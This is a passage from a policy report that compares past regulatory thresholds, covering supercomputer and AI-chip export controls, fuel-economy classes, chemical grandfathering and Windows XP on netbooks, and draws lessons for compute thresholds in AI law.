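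The test's weakest part is the evidence for its two bounds. Goodman and colleagues had about three months for their study and admitted that engineers' answers about minimum requirements could be subjective. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 review of the decision that relied on the study, found that the study had two significant limitations. Critics complained in particular that it had little empirical evidence for calling the computers uncontrollable. A second GAO report from 1998, also titled *Export Controls*, added that, except for nuclear weapons, the government had not worked out at what performance levels particular countries might use the machines. Without that information nobody could calculate the upper bound for China or India, and Goodman and colleagues had used American projects instead.

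The study's projections were fairly good for single computers. It projected that the lower bound would pass 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. In October 1999, a server with eight ordinary Pentium processors reached about 9,000 MTOPS, and in August 2000 the government expected eight-processor machines with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The forecast was perhaps a year early for servers of this kind. It may have been more accurate than that, because the study also counted larger servers with up to 64 processors. The projections were much too low for groups of computers working together.

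### Clusters

A cluster is a set of separate computers that share a task over a network. In May 1999 an advisory committee to the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. That was more than four times the 16,000 projected for single machines, and two and a half times the 28,000 limit that the president set for tier 3 in August 2000. The rule rated individual machines, so a buyer could legally import the parts for a cluster even if a single computer with the same performance would have needed a licence.

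GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) concluded that this made the system ineffective. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, and quoted a warning from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". It also found that raising the limit to 70,000 would not solve the problem, because government and industry experts no longer considered MTOPS a valid measure. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out factors such as the time needed to fetch data from memory.

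Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 but left them out of the lower bound. Networks then were 10 to 100 times worse than a supercomputer's internal connections in both bandwidth and delay. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent parts, such as image analysis, but poorly on weather prediction, where the processors must constantly exchange results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO in 2000 that clusters were still much harder to operate than to build. A 70,000-MTOPS cluster was therefore not a full substitute for a supercomputer with that rating, but it could run many applications that the limit was supposed to keep out of reach.

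### How long revisions took

The president could raise a limit quickly, but Congress slowed the process. The 1997 law required a report on each change for tier 3, covering the foreign availability of the newly released computers, their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. The new notification level could take effect only six months after the report. Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

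The delay gave Congress time to examine the decision, but the reports gave it too little information. GAO found that the August 2000 report discussed 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. The report did not explain how any of them would affect American security if China or Russia could run them. It also omitted the fact that clusters had already passed the limit.

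In practice, officials based the limits on what chipmakers planned to sell. The limits of 6,500 and 12,300 MTOPS announced in July 1999 were just above the speeds expected a year later from servers with four and eight Pentium processors (6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS). The limit of 28,000 was slightly above the 26,000-MTOPS servers due in early 2001. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the limit of 190,000 corresponded to a popular server design with 32 Itanium chips. This method kept mass-market products legal for some months, but it followed only the lower bound of the test, and nobody checked whether the limits were still below the upper bound.

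Replacing the measure took much longer than raising the limit. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete before the MTOPS rules were in force. By 1999 there were several proposals to replace MTOPS, and in December 2000 GAO called for an expert panel. The Commerce and Defense Departments disagreed, saying that they were already studying the matter, but could not show GAO any such study. The government did its own review in 2004, and in April 2005 it proposed a new limit to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls. They agreed that December, and the American rule took effect in April 2006.

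*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, describes two flaws in the old measure, MTOPS. Cheap processors had gained special circuits for video and sound, which perform many operations on short numbers. MTOPS counted those operations and so overstated the scientific computing power of ordinary PCs by up to a factor of two. It also underrated vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and were more useful for some military work.

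The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits:

adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A vector machine, with a weight of 0.9, would reach it at about 0.83 teraflops, and an ordinary one, with a weight of 0.3, only at 2.5. The bureau chose this level partly because China already had clusters of ordinary computers among the 500 fastest systems in the world. It thus stopped trying to restrict machines it could no longer control and concentrated on specialised ones.

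Later revisions were slow too. The Wassenaar members agreed to raise the limit in December 2009, but the president did not report to Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's copy of the rule, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. After another agreement in December 2015, the report went to Congress in June 2016 and the rule appeared that September, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

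Regulators never updated some of the figures. One provision on reviewing licence applications still used a mid-1990s figure of 500 MTOPS, which the bureau admitted in 2006 had been "repeatedly overlooked" as the main limit rose. The limit for tier 4 countries remained at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip, when a new desktop computer in 2004 ran at 6,000 or more. This hardly mattered for tier 4 countries, which were under a near-total ban, but in a rule meant to cover only advanced machines, such a low limit would have covered ordinary desktops too.

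### AI chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department began restricting exports of AI chips to China. According to GAO, the department acted because China could use advanced chips to modernise its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. The rule covered only chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing and a threshold for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips.

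The processing limit was 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

The limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, was 600 gigabytes per second, the same as the A100's speed. This speed matters for training because a large model is spread over many chips that must keep exchanging results.

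The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a chip that met only one fell outside it. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect reduced to 400 gigabytes per second and its processing power unchanged. In 2023 it did the same with its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. American software companies had done something similar in the 1990s, when they sold weakened encryption abroad.

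The slower connections were a handicap that engineers could partly overcome. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its technical report describes how it reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing blocks for communication, so that data could move while the other blocks calculated. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives its training compute:

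6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model was trained on chips designed to stay below the export-control threshold, and its training compute was about a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

The Commerce Department closed the gap in October 2023, a year after the first rule. It dropped the interconnect condition and restricted any chip with a "total processing performance" of 4,800 or more. It also limited performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This addressed the problem that clusters had caused in the 1990s, because without it a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several smaller ones, each below 4,800. A second, lower band covered somewhat weaker chips, those with a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density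 of at least 3.2.

| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Interconnect (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | Not covered | Covered |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Not covered | Covered |
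| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |

The new limits also applied to a consumer product, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card for gamers. Within three months, Nvidia released a version for China with about 11% fewer processing cores, which brought it just under the performance limit of 4,800.

The H20 was Nvidia's main response for data centres. Its performance was 1.3 per cent below the lower band's starting point of 2,400, and its density was too low for the other part of that band. It had about 15 per cent of the H100's processing power, which made it a poor chip for training. But the 2023 rule did not limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory, and the H20's was about a fifth higher than the H100's.

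Memory bandwidth is often what limits inference, the stage at which a finished model answers questions. To produce each token for a single user, a chip must read all of the model's active parameters. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters that take up one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The maximum speeds are then:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens per second

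The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each time the chip reads the parameters it can use them for every user, so calculation speed matters more. Still, the rule was based on the assumption that a chip's value depends on its processing power, which became less true as companies began to use reasoning models, which generate long chains of text before they answer.

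A December 2024 rule restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, but it did not apply to memory already built into a chip such as the H20. In April 2025, about 18 months after the rule that the H20 had been designed around, the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect speed. The letter took effect at once, whereas a new rule would have taken months to draft. But the government could reverse it just as easily, and in July it told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

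The next change of threshold, in January 2026, loosened the rules. The Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for China if a chip's total processing performance was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It would instead consider these exports case by case, with conditions that include testing by an independent laboratory in the United States and a cap on volume relative to American sales. Nvidia's H200, which has almost seven times the processing power of the H20, is within both limits. The new thresholds covered memory bandwidth, which the 2023 thresholds had omitted, but were high enough to allow much stronger chips. A threshold can therefore move because a government has changed its policy, even if the technology and the danger are the same.

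### How far the comparison holds for AI models

The Goodman test can be applied to models, with open-weight models setting the lower bound. A January 2025 US rule came close to doing this. It would have required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The exemption would have expanded to cover more powerful closed models as open ones improved, without a new rule. The exemption was never tested because the Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply.

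The lower bound matters less for safety laws than for export controls. An export control on a widely available computer achieves almost nothing. But California can still require a developer to test its model and report accidents when a similar model is free to download, and this benefits the developer's users. These requirements protect less against people who want to misuse a model, because they can choose the one with the fewest safeguards.

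The two kinds of rule also tend to go out of date in opposite directions. As computers got faster, a growing number of harmless products exceeded the MTOPS limits, and their makers had a strong incentive to complain. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry pressure built up. With AI models, as training methods improve, dangerous abilities become possible in models below a fixed compute threshold. The developers of those models benefit from delays in updating the threshold, so they are unlikely to tell a regulator about the problem.

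Nvidia's A800 suggests that a company can easily design around a threshold when the restricted feature can be reduced without losing much of what customers want. The A800 lost a third of its interconnect speed but none of its processing power, so it was still worth buying. Training compute is harder to separate from what customers want, which is why Heim and Koessler doubt that developers can easily evade a compute threshold. But the H20 shows that such features can become easier to separate over time. Once inference became a larger part of AI work, a chip with little processing power and fast memory was more useful than the 2023 rule implied. Similarly, a model with modest training compute can do more when it reasons for longer or works in a team of agents, much as ordinary computers could do more when linked in clusters.

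The comparison is weakest once a product has been sold. Computers and chips are physical objects, so governments can count, inspect and sometimes recover them. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe how a Sun computer sold without a licence to a Chinese military institute in 1997 was back in the United States that November. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move 16 IBM computers out of a nuclear weapons centre. Governments can't track every chip, however. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced a case against a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. But each smuggled chip still has to be bought and shipped, and it can do only a limited amount of computing.

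Copying model weights costs almost nothing. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under two hours, and the 8-billion-parameter version in about two minutes. When the Commerce Department restricted the H800 chip in October 2023, Chinese companies kept the ones they had but could no longer legally buy more. A regulator could lower a compute threshold to cover an open-weight model that was already public and place duties on its developer, but anyone with a copy could keep using and sharing the model.

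## Product standards that treat old or light products more leniently

Two American laws of the 1970s, on fuel economy and on chemicals, deliberately treated some products more leniently. Light trucks had a looser fuel standard than cars, and chemicals already on the market needed no safety review. Light trucks now make up two-thirds of new American vehicles, and most of the older chemicals have still not had a full review. Economists theorize that a rule can produce such results by making the strictly regulated product more expensive.

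### Light trucks

Congress ordered fuel-economy standards in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo. They apply to the average of all the vehicles a manufacturer sells in a class, with separate classes for cars and light trucks. Cars had to average 27.5 miles per gallon (mpg) for most of the years from 1985 to 2010, while light trucks had to average only 20.7 mpg from 1996 to 2004.

NHTSA (2025), the road safety agency that sets the standards, describes light trucks as vehicles that are not mainly for carrying people, or that have significant features for off-road driving. According to EPA (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency's yearly report on new vehicles, a pickup qualifies because of its open cargo bed. A sport utility vehicle (SUV) can qualify if it has high ground clearance and similar features, along with either four-wheel drive or a loaded weight above 6,000 pounds. So the two-wheel-drive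 version of a small SUV may count as a car and the four-wheel-drive version as a truck.

A manufacturer could improve both its car and truck fuel-economy averages by moving a vehicle into the truck class. A family wagon that got 24 mpg would lower the car average, which had to reach 27.5 mpg, but raise the truck average, which had to reach 20.7 mpg. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small hatchback, counted as a light truck because removing its rear seats left a flat floor. Subaru's 2005 Outback also qualified after the company raised its ground clearance.

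Until the 2011 model year, fuel-economy standards did not cover passenger vehicles with a loaded weight above 8,500 pounds, such as the Ford Excursion and Hummer H2. The standards now cover passenger vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The heavier vehicles were also missing from some official figures. *New Passenger Car and Light Truck Sales*, a federal data series for 1985 to 2005, counts light trucks only up to 8,500 pounds.

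The table shows EPA's figures for the share of new vehicles in each group. EPA applies today's definitions to every year, so changes in the definitions do not explain the increase.

| Model year | All light trucks | SUVs classed as trucks | Pickups | Vans and minivans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 19.3% | 1.7% | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| 1985 | 24.8% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 5.9% |
| 1995 | 36.5% | 10.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% |
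| 2005 | 44.4% | 20.6% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| 2015 | 42.6% | 28.1% | 10.7% | 3.9% |
| 2024 | 65.7% | 49.6% | 14.1% | 2.0% |

Pickups had almost the same share in 2024 as in 1975. Nearly all the growth came from SUVs, which most families use as they once used a car. Average fuel economy fell from 21.3 mpg in 1985 to 19.9 in 2005, although it rose slightly for sedans and SUVs and more for vans. The change in what people bought accounts for the whole decline, since the average would still have been 21.3 if the 2005 vehicles had sold in the proportions of 1985.

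### How much of the shift the rule caused

Fuel prices affected the shift. The truck share fell from 44.4 per cent in 2005 to 37.2 per cent in 2010, a period that included record petrol prices and a deep recession. It rose from 40.7 per cent in 2014 to 55.6 per cent in 2019, after oil prices collapsed. Jacobsen and van Benthem, in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, found a similar response among used vehicles. A $1 change in the price of a gallon of petrol changes the number of fuel-efficient vehicles scrapped, relative to inefficient ones, by 16 per cent.

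Consumer taste mattered as well. SUVs also grew to about half of new car sales in Europe, where they are subject to the same fleet standards as other cars, though these made some allowance for weight. Other US policies favoured trucks. Imported trucks have faced a 25 per cent tariff since 1964, and the federal tax on inefficient new cars does not apply to SUVs or pickups.

The best evidence that the rule itself had an effect comes from vehicles near the boundary. Among SUVs with a test weight of 4,000 pounds or less, the share that met the definition of a truck reached 77 per cent in 2024, the highest since at least 2000. The rule gave manufacturers a reason to build them that way, but many buyers also want four-wheel drive. The fuel-economy rule probably contributed to the growth of SUVs, but cheap fuel and consumer taste might have produced much of it anyway.

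Reforms narrowed the gap but did not remove it. By 2011 the standards for both classes depended on a vehicle's footprint, the area between its four wheels, and larger vehicles had easier targets. This reduced the advantage of selling a small vehicle as a truck, but it favoured larger vehicles within each class. The average footprint grew by 5.4 per cent between 2008 and 2024. This was more than the growth within any single type of vehicle, because buyers also moved to larger types. Trucks kept their separate targets, and in 2024 NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy Standards for Passenger Cars and Light Trucks* raised the standard for cars by 2 per cent a year from 2027 but did not start raising the standard for trucks until 2029.

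The government has since moved to weaken the standards for both classes. Congress cut the fine for missing them to zero in July 2025, and that December NHTSA proposed resetting them for model years 2022 to 2031 in *The Safer Affordable Fuel-Efficient (SAFE) Vehicles Rule III* (2025). *Final CAFE redo coming soon* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that the final version had passed White House review in August 2026 and that the draft's target was an average of 34.5 mpg. EPA abolished its separate greenhouse gas standards for vehicles in February 2026.

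### Chemicals already on the market

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated new chemicals more strictly than existing ones. A company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify EPA 90 days in advance, and the agency could restrict it. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce went onto a list of existing substances and stayed on sale without review. To restrict one of them, EPA first had to show that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk and that the restriction was the "least burdensome" way to address that risk.

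GAO reported in 2005 that EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals and had required testing of fewer than 200. One of the five was asbestos. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most of its uses, but a federal court overturned most of the ban in 1991 because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. EPA did not try again to restrict any existing chemical under the same power for decades.

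In 2016, Congress removed the "least burdensome" test and told EPA to evaluate existing chemicals in order of priority. EPA has about three years to finish each evaluation and must have at least 20 high-priority ones in progress at any time. It must also decide on the safety of each new chemical before production starts, whereas under the old law a company could go ahead if EPA did nothing for 90 days.

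By the end of 2024, EPA had issued final restrictions on five of the first ten chemicals it chose: the main commercial form of asbestos and four solvents, including trichloroethylene. It had also restricted five long-lasting chemicals that Congress wanted handled quickly. This was more than the agency had done in the previous 40 years. It then postponed parts of the trichloroethylene rule during a court case.

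EPA asked companies which chemicals they still made or imported, and found that about 42,000 of the 86,000 on its list were in use. At 20 evaluations every three years, it would take more than 6,000 years to evaluate all the chemicals in use. Many are probably harmless enough not to need a full evaluation, but somebody has to decide which ones.

A comparison with Europe suggests that compliance costs affect how many new products appear. The European Community also exempted the chemicals on its market in 1981, about 100,000 of them, but it required tests on a new chemical once a company sold 10 kilograms of it a year. In the United States, only about 15 per cent of notices for new chemicals included any health or safety tests. Companies added some 20,000 chemicals to the American list in about 25 years, but introduced only about 2,700 in Europe in 20. The two systems counted differently, particularly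 for plastics and other polymers, so the true difference is smaller. The European Commission estimated in a 2001 policy paper that the exempted chemicals still made up more than 99 per cent of the volume on the market.

### Why owners keep old products longer

In 1982 the economist Howard Gruenspecht worked out how an emissions standard for new cars affects old ones. Stavins (2005), in *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, a review that appeared in final form in 2006, sets out the model. It starts with the owner of a broken car, who repairs it if:

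value in working order − scrap value > cost of repair

Suppose a car needs a repair that costs $1,800. It would be worth $2,000 in working order and $300 as scrap, so the repair would add only $1,700 to its value, and the owner scraps it. Now suppose a stricter standard makes new cars more expensive, and some buyers look for used ones instead. If this raises the value of the working car to $2,200, the repair would add $1,900, and the owner repairs the car.

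Stavins gives a more general version for any machine that costs more to maintain as it ages. The owner runs it until the yearly cost of maintenance equals the yearly revenue, and competition keeps revenue just high enough to pay for the machine over its life. If we ignore interest and assume that yearly maintenance rises steadily by an amount *c*, a machine that lasts *T* years earns *cT* a year, or *cT*² in total. Maintenance takes half of this, and the other half must cover the purchase price *M*:

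*cT*² ÷ 2 = *M*, so *T* = √(2*M* ÷ *c*)

If a machine costs $20,000 and its yearly maintenance cost rises by $400 each year, its owner minimizes the average yearly cost by replacing it after 10 years. If a new safety rule adds 21 per cent to the price, a machine costs $24,200 and the best replacement age rises to 11 years. A rule that applies only to new machines therefore makes owners keep their machines longer, including the older ones it exempts.

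Whether pollution rises depends on how much dirtier the old products are. Suppose 100 people would buy new cars that each emit 4 units of pollution a year, and a standard cuts this to 3. Five of the buyers keep an old car instead, and the other 95 emit 95 fewer units in total. If each old car emits 10 units, the five emit 30 more than they would have in new cars without the standard, and total pollution falls by 65. If each emits 40, they emit 180 more, and total pollution rises by 85. The increase is temporary, because owners eventually scrap the old cars while more clean ones arrive each year.

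Gruenspecht estimated that the stricter American standards of 1981 reduced sales of new cars by 2 to 5 per cent over the first five years. They raised carbon monoxide emissions by about 1 per cent and hydrocarbon emissions by up to 2 per cent over the first four years, while nitrogen oxides fell from the start. After six years all three were lower than they would have been without the stricter standards, and by 1990 carbon monoxide was down by 4.5 per cent and hydrocarbons by 15 per cent. He also calculated that a $250 payment for scrapping 15-year-old cars would have given better results than the standards alone.

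According to Stavins, the problem is worst for products that last a long time, get dirtier as they age, or have much cleaner newer versions. Power stations and buildings are typical cases, since the "short term" in which pollution may rise can last for decades.

He also explains why lawmakers keep writing such rules. It is often cheaper to build pollution controls into a new plant than to add them to an old one, and many people think it unfair to change the rules for something already built. Existing firms also benefit from strict standards for new plants, which keep competitors out. People who already own a product can organise to protect it, while future buyers have no such group. In the 1960s, for example, Californian drivers organised and defeated a plan to make them fit pollution controls to their cars.

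### Tests on used cars and power plants

Jacobsen and van Benthem tested the theory with American vehicle registrations and used-car prices, mainly from 1999 to 2009. They used changes in petrol prices, which alter the value of efficient used cars relative to inefficient ones, because factors such as repair costs affect both used-car prices and scrappage and would distort a direct comparison. A 10 per cent increase in a used vehicle's value reduced the rate at which owners scrapped it by about 7 per cent. Among 19-year-old vehicles, the yearly scrappage rate would fall from 14.4 to about 13.4 per cent.

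Jacobsen and van Benthem then put this result into a model of fuel-economy standards and found that 13 to 16 per cent of the expected fuel savings would be lost because people would keep older vehicles, particularly heavy ones with large engines. In a later comment to regulators, they warned against using their work to estimate how standards change the total number of vehicles on the road, which they had not studied.

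Exhaust standards have worked very well despite this loss. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* finds that air pollution per mile from new American vehicles has fallen by more than 99 per cent since the 1960s. As a result, old vehicles account for a larger share of the remaining pollution. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Are Vehicle Air Pollution Standards Effective, Efficient, and Equitable* notes that an older vehicle's pollution often does more damage than the vehicle is worth.

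Coal power plants are a harder test of this leniency because they last so long. New Source Review, a federal programme introduced in 1977, in effect required large new coal boilers to have scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites estimates that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million, plus $0.8 million to $2 million a year to run. The programme exempted existing boilers unless their owners made major modifications. Congress expected most of them to close within about 30 years, but more than 40 per cent of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still running in 2018.

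Old boilers might have lasted that long anyway, so *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares exempt and regulated boilers, allowing for their characteristics and for other pollution rules. The published version estimates that the exemption reduced a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, which implies a yearly chance of about 1.6 per cent instead of 4 per cent. At those rates, 72 per cent of exempt boilers would still be running after 20 years, compared with 44 per cent without the exemption.

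Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or nearly seven weeks. The study estimates that the extra sulphur dioxide caused up to $2.5 billion in damage a year. That figure is much less certain than the effect on closures, since the 2022 draft estimated up to $65 billion.

The evidence that such rules increase total pollution is weaker. Heutel (2010), in *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, modelled owners' decisions with data on about 1,800 boilers a year from 1985 to 1995. In 1985, 87 per cent of boilers were exempt from the federal standards for new plants. Stricter standards for new boilers would have reduced investment, as the theory predicts, but would not have raised emissions, because owners would mostly have given up coal-fired boilers rather than cleaner oil and gas ones. But ending the exemption in 1985 would still have cut emissions by 60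 per cent within ten years.

Under the rule on major modifications, an old plant could lose its exemption if its owner improved it too much. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that owners of vulnerable plants invested less in them when the government enforced this rule more strictly, but found no discernible effect on emissions.

### When an AI tier could have the same effect

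A tier can thus help the products it doesn't cover to dominate the market. This could happen with AI models only if compliance were expensive relative to the price of a covered model and close substitutes existed below the threshold.

The cost condition looks hard to meet under current American laws. A scrubber adds to the cost of every new boiler, but a safety framework or a set of tests costs about the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 4 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, the level at which the heavier state duties begin, but 0.2 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Because the cost does not rise with each answer the model gives, a developer also has little reason to pass it on in the price. Duties could matter more if they delayed a release by months, required checks on every conversation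 or made the model refuse many legitimate requests, because customers would then have a reason to switch even if the price stayed the same.

Substitutes for large AI models are easier to find, at least for simple work. A small model may summarise an email about as well as a large one. If it also costs a tenth as much, most customers will choose it with or without a safety law, so its popularity wouldn't show that the tier caused them to switch. The tier affects only customers who would have chosen the covered model if it had no extra duties.

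Developers could also design for the lenient category, as carmakers did. A developer that planned to train a model with 1.05 × 10^26 operations could stop at 9.5 × 10^25 and lose very little capability. One that planned to use 10^27 would have to give up about nine-tenths of its compute, which is too much to sacrifice to avoid some paperwork. The incentive is therefore strongest for models planned just above the threshold, as it was for small SUVs that needed only four-wheel drive and more ground clearance to count as trucks.

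The comparison with old cars and boilers is less exact. Model weights do not wear out, so maintenance never forces anyone to retire a model, but better models appear every few months, which gives users a strong reason to switch. A company that offers a model only through its own service can also withdraw it from everyone at once, while a carmaker cannot do this with cars it has sold.

The rule on major modifications is closer to current AI law. California requires a new report when a developer substantially modifies a frontier model, and the EU's later deadline for older models may give providers a reason to keep those models in service. If these duties became expensive, a developer might delay a substantial update, including one that made the model safer. A report now costs far less than a scrubber, so the incentive to delay is probably weak.

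Even a large shift to uncovered models would not necessarily increase the risk. Gruenspecht's result depends on old cars polluting more than new ones. An older or smaller AI model may have weaker safeguards, but it may also be less able to help someone build a weapon. If so, a customer who switches to it reduces the danger that frontier laws mainly address.

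## Security baselines in software platforms and internet encryption

Software companies also set minimum standards and must decide what to do about cheap or old products that cannot meet them. Microsoft kept selling an older, less secure version of Windows for cheap laptops. Google let slow phones go without encryption until its engineers designed a faster method. Many web servers still accepted a deliberately weak form of encryption 15 years after the United States relaxed the export rules that had led to it.

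### Windows XP on cheap laptops

Windows Vista, which Microsoft released to consumers in January 2007, had better protection than Windows XP (2001). For example, it loaded programs at unpredictable places in memory, which makes many attacks harder. It also needed a much more powerful computer. The table compares Vista's minimum requirements, from Tom's Hardware's *800 MHz enough to run Vista, says Microsoft*, with the specifications of typical netbooks, small laptops that cost less than $500, from Microsoft's *Windows on Netbook PCs* (2009).

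| | Memory | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Windows XP Home, minimum | 128 MB | 1.5 GB |
| Windows Vista, minimum | 512 MB | 20 GB, of which Vista fills 15 GB |
| Early netbook | 512 MB or less | 1–4 GB |
| Netbook in April 2009 | 1 GB | Up to 160 GB |

Vista did not fit on early netbooks, and many manufacturers installed Linux, a free operating system, instead. Microsoft had planned to stop selling most XP licences on 30 June 2008. That April it made an exception for low-cost laptops, which could be sold with XP Home until the later of June 2010 or a year after the next version of Windows came out. In the announcement, reproduced in Lunarsoft's *Microsoft Announces Extended Availability of Windows XP Home for ULCPCs*, a Microsoft manager called Vista "more secure" but said XP's performance and cost suited these devices. Windows 7 came out in October 2009, so the exception lasted until October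 2010. Microsoft's support for XP was due to end in April 2014, which left the last of these netbooks with three and a half years of security updates.

Microsoft limited the exception to low-powered laptops. ITBusiness.ca reported on confidential documents in which Microsoft offered XP Home to manufacturers for $26 to $32 a copy, with discounts of up to $10. To qualify, a laptop could have at most a 10.2-inch screen, an 80 GB drive, 1 GB of memory and a single-core 1 GHz processor, although Microsoft allowed some faster chips. Microsoft apparently wanted to stop cheap laptops from taking sales from Vista machines. Manufacturers therefore had a reason to keep a laptop weak enough to qualify for XP, just as a developer may have a reason to keep a model below a compute threshold.

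In June 2008 Microsoft extended the exception to low-cost desktops (Microsoft, 2008). By July the limits had risen to 14.1 inches for screens and 160 GB for storage, according to IDG News Service's *Microsoft eases hardware terms for XP* (2008), and manufacturers could also choose the most basic edition of Vista.

The exempt group grew much faster than some forecasters expected. The research firm IDC forecast that sales of low-cost laptops would reach 9 million by 2012, according to ITBusiness.ca, while Microsoft expected 10 to 13 million in 2008 alone. By most counts, sales passed 9 million before the end of 2008. In December 2008, netbooks made up about 12 per cent of laptop sales, according to eWeek. Microsoft reported that Windows' share of American netbook sales rose from under 10 per cent in the first half of 2008 to 96 per cent in February 2009. The 96 per cent includes any netbooks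 with Vista, but most had XP.

By then a typical netbook exceeded Vista's published minimum for memory and storage, so hardware no longer fully explained the exception. Competition from Linux was another reason. An official at one PC maker said Linux had made inroads in cheap laptops and that Microsoft wanted to stop it. It is unclear how much security netbook buyers lost, because many would otherwise have bought a Linux machine or no computer, rather than a more expensive one with Vista.

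In 2008, Computerworld's *Microsoft extends XP through 2010 for ultra-low-cost laptops* reported that Microsoft had no plans to adapt Vista to these machines. But Microsoft tested the next version, Windows 7, on netbooks from early in its development and planned for them to be able to run any edition. This did more to solve the problem than the XP exception had, because buyers no longer had to choose between a cheap laptop and a current operating system.

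### WannaCry and the end of XP support

Microsoft stopped issuing Windows XP patches to the general public in April 2014, but organisations could still pay for them, as TechRadar's *Microsoft sends out a Windows XP patch to block new ransomware* explains. In May 2017, a program called WannaCry began to spread through a flaw in Windows file sharing. It encrypted the files on each machine and demanded payment to unlock them. WannaCry affected more than 200,000 organisations in 150 countries, according to Colon's *Windows 7 Computers Impacted Most By WannaCry, Experts Say*.

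Microsoft responded by giving every XP user a free patch, which its *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls a "highly unusual step". The company already maintained XP for paying customers, so the main change was who could get the patch.

The infection data do not support early news reports that blamed XP for the attack. Kaspersky Lab, a security company, found that about 98 per cent of the infected machines it saw ran Windows 7. Its research director, Costin Raiu, told Computerworld that it had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently caused by testers infecting their own machines. Ars Technica points out that Kaspersky's figures cover only computers with Kaspersky software. Another security firm, BitSight, put the Windows 7 share at 67 per cent.

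Britain's National Health Service, one of the best-known victims, had a similar experience. Healthcare Innovation's *"Simple Actions" Could Have Protected NHS from WannaCry* quotes a National Audit Office investigation that found most of the infected devices ran unpatched Windows 7, while a minority ran XP. The auditors also concluded that better firewall management would have protected the organisations whether or not they had patched their computers.

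Microsoft still supported Windows 7 in 2017 and had released a patch for the flaw that March, two months before the attack. Most victims therefore had access to the patch but had not installed it. In AI law, this would be closer to weak enforcement than to a coverage gap. Longer public support for XP would have prevented few of the infections.

The data do not show that XP was safe, however. XP had the same flaw, but Raiu explained that the worm's code worked only on Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008. XP was also running on only about 5 to 7 per cent of desktop computers by then, so it would have made up a small share of infections even if the worm had worked equally well on it. If the attackers had written their code for XP, its users would have had no free patch until the attack was under way.

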